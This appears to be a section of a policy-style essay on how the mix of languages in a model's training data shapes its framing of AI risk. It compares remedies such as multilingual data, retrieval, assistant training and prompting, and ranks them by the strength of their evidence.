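Only new writing helps where almost nothing exists to repeat or translate. Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Translating Safety* that translation is a poor substitute in safety testing because translated prompts can lose their harmful meaning, or any meaning at all. The team instead paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Filipino, to write prompts about harms. The writers marked each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history, and a translated English list could not have supplied the local ones.

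Training on the local harms also made models better at avoiding the global ones. This suggests that attention to local problems need not come at the expense of shared ones, although the experiment covered harmful replies, not opinions about AI.

Texts written in other languages can still depend on English sources for their ideas. *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026) announces a newsletter whose author found very little rigorous AI safety material in Spanish. The author writes directly in Spanish, but wants to explain the field's existing ideas to newcomers. This is useful, but it may pass on the framing of the English texts the author learned from. Funders who want other framings would have to support people who start from other problems, such as labour organisers, doctors or legal scholars.

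Funders should also care about where the work appears. Pages are most likely to enter a corpus if search engines can reach them, they permit crawlers, and each language version has its own address. A report published only as a PDF should have a web page with the full text as well. Authors can then submit the site to the Web Languages Project. These steps cost very little compared with the research. They are based on how crawlers work, but nobody has tested them on safety writing.

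### Changing assistant training

Developers can also change the training that turns a model into a chatbot, without changing the corpus. Weeber and colleagues used this approach to shift models' political opinions, and training in English also shifted the opinions expressed in four other Western European languages. A developer might use the same method to teach a model to mention several starting points when someone asks about AI risk, and this behavior might carry over to languages not used in the training.

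Peppin and colleagues describe a broader trial with Aya 101, a model that covers 101 languages. Its developers collected safe refusals from another model, translated them automatically and trained Aya on them. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%. But the general quality of the model's answers got worse. A developer who trained a model to list other communities' concerns might face a similar trade-off, with every answer becoming longer and vaguer.

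Correcting the imbalance through assistant training gives a few people a great deal of influence, because a small team writes the examples, whereas millions of people wrote the text in the corpus. If everyone on the team thinks of AI risk mainly as loss of control, the examples may mention labour and surveillance only as afterthoughts.

### Remedies at the time of use

Retrieval lets a chatbot search a collection of documents and read the relevant ones before it answers. A program could translate a question about AI risk into several languages, search in each, and give the model a few passages with their sources. The model could then use texts that weren't in its training data, which matters most for recent documents. For example, the zh-ai-community index includes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, which is too recent to be in the training data of a model trained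 in early 2026.

In Lu and colleagues' test, one model often failed to find foreign-language evidence, though it could use most of this evidence once it had it. A hand-picked collection of documents would avoid much of this problem, but whoever picked the documents would decide which viewpoints it included. A model may also not search at all if it already has a confident answer about the greatest danger from AI.

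Users can instead ask the same question in several languages and compare the answers. This can expose a default that changes with language, such as the pro-China shift that Guey and colleagues measured in Mandarin. It works less well on values that hardly change with the language of the prompt. The language a model reasons in could also matter, since Touchent found that it affected decisions in a war game more than the prompt's language did. A user who writes in Swahili could ask the model to reason in Swahili too, if it can.

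The answers have to be combined with care. If four of the five begin with loss of control and one begins with the treatment of data labellers, a summary of only the majority view would omit the one thing the user gained by asking five times. The user should also not read the Swahili answer as the opinion of Swahili speakers, since Qi and colleagues found that Chinese prompts did not reliably improve predictions of Chinese opinion.

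The easiest remedy is to ask the model whose framing it is using and who would begin with a different danger. This addresses the universality claim directly without changing the model's main answer. In Wang and Suresh's study, models almost stopped comparing countries once they had to give a single best answer, which is indirect evidence that such instructions matter. Asking for more perspectives might have the opposite effect.

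But the model could get the labels wrong. It might call loss of control an American concern, which would misrepresent Zeng Yi and the *Qiushi* essay, or invent a single "African view" that Orembo and Ireri's team would both reject. Asking it to name an author or document for each view would make such mistakes easier to catch. A developer could add the instruction to the chatbot's system prompt, so that it also helped users who wouldn't think to ask.

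### Objections to rebalancing

Text from a censored web can carry a government's framing. Quadrupling the Chinese text in the corpus that Waight and colleagues examined would also quadruple its state-coordinated writing, from about 3.1 million documents to 12.4 million. The state's requirements also extend to chatbots' answers. One document among the standards that CSET translated lists more than 30 safety risks, some of them familiar everywhere, such as leaks of personal data, and includes guidelines on how chatbots should answer questions about China's political system.

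This objection is strong against adding unreviewed Chinese text but much weaker against adding selected work. A developer could remove articles that match scripted news and upsample work by the scholars who disagree with one another about AI. Some official documents belong in the corpus anyway, because a model can't describe the Chinese government's position without training on text that states it. The danger is that the model will repeat the position as its own. English text doesn't avoid this problem, because English crawls also contain state media.

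A second objection is that giving each concern equal weight does not ensure accuracy. If advanced AI could escape human control, giving that danger a third of the space, beside labour conditions and information security, could mislead people about what threatens them most. If the fear turned out to be baseless, the same share could lead them to overestimate the danger. The number of texts on each side is weak evidence of which is right.

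The objection applies to any remedy that aims for equal numbers, but not to one that only makes the model report who holds which view and on what evidence. The sentence "Loss of control worries many researchers, and labour organisers in Nairobi put working conditions first" describes what people think, so it can be accurate whichever danger is greater. A model should judge separately how likely each danger is, using experiments, incident records and argument.

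*ShapleyLaw* (2026) offers a method for calculating the best proportions of languages for a model, but the developer must first enter a weight for the importance of each language, which is a judgment that mathematics can't make. Using test scores to choose the proportions also involves a judgment about what matters. Peppin and colleagues found that 84.9% of the geography questions in the MMLU test concern only North America or Europe, so a mixture chosen for its MMLU score would reflect that emphasis.

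Weighting languages by their numbers of speakers, which sounds fairer, would raise Chinese from about 5% of Common Crawl's pages to 14% and cut German from 6% to 1.6%. German criticism of surveillance would then make up a smaller share of the data, although nobody had judged its arguments. Keeping the web's proportions is also a choice, and it favours whoever publishes and links the most. Developers have to choose some mixture, but they can publish it with their reasons so that outsiders can dispute the choice.

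### The remedies ranked by evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about how well trials support each remedy as a way to change a model's default framing. It puts experiments on models' answers or actions first, tests of language skill second, and counts of texts third.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding or repeating selected texts in training | Experiments changed models' conduct as AIs and their descriptions of China | That framings of AI risk respond in the same way |
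| 2 | Changing assistant training | English training moved political opinions in five languages | That it works for AI risk and beyond Western Europe |
| 3 | Retrieval from non-English sources | One model answered well when given documents in 12 languages | That what works for facts works for priorities |
| 4 | Asking whose framing it is | Instructions changed how often models compared countries | That models would name the right people |
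| 5 | Prompting in several languages | Large effects on questions about laws and China, small ones on personal values | That AI risk is more like the first group |
| 6 | Translating original work into English | Facts rarely passed between languages in small models | That translated arguments would change English answers |
| 7 | Rebalancing languages | Good experiments, but on language skill | Any effect on framing |
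| 8 | Funding original work | Native speakers supplied local harms for safety training | That the work would reach a corpus and change a model |
| 9 | Adding crawler seeds | Counts of donated addresses | How many pages they add, and on what subjects |
| 10 | Translating English work outward | Counts of articles and grants | That it would widen the range of views at all |

A remedy ranked low in the table can still be important. Chinese safety writing already exists in quantity, so a developer could start with the highest-ranked remedies, using scholars' essays that are now hard to find inside PDFs. Swahili has almost no safety writing for those remedies to use until someone pays for it to be written and a crawler finds it.
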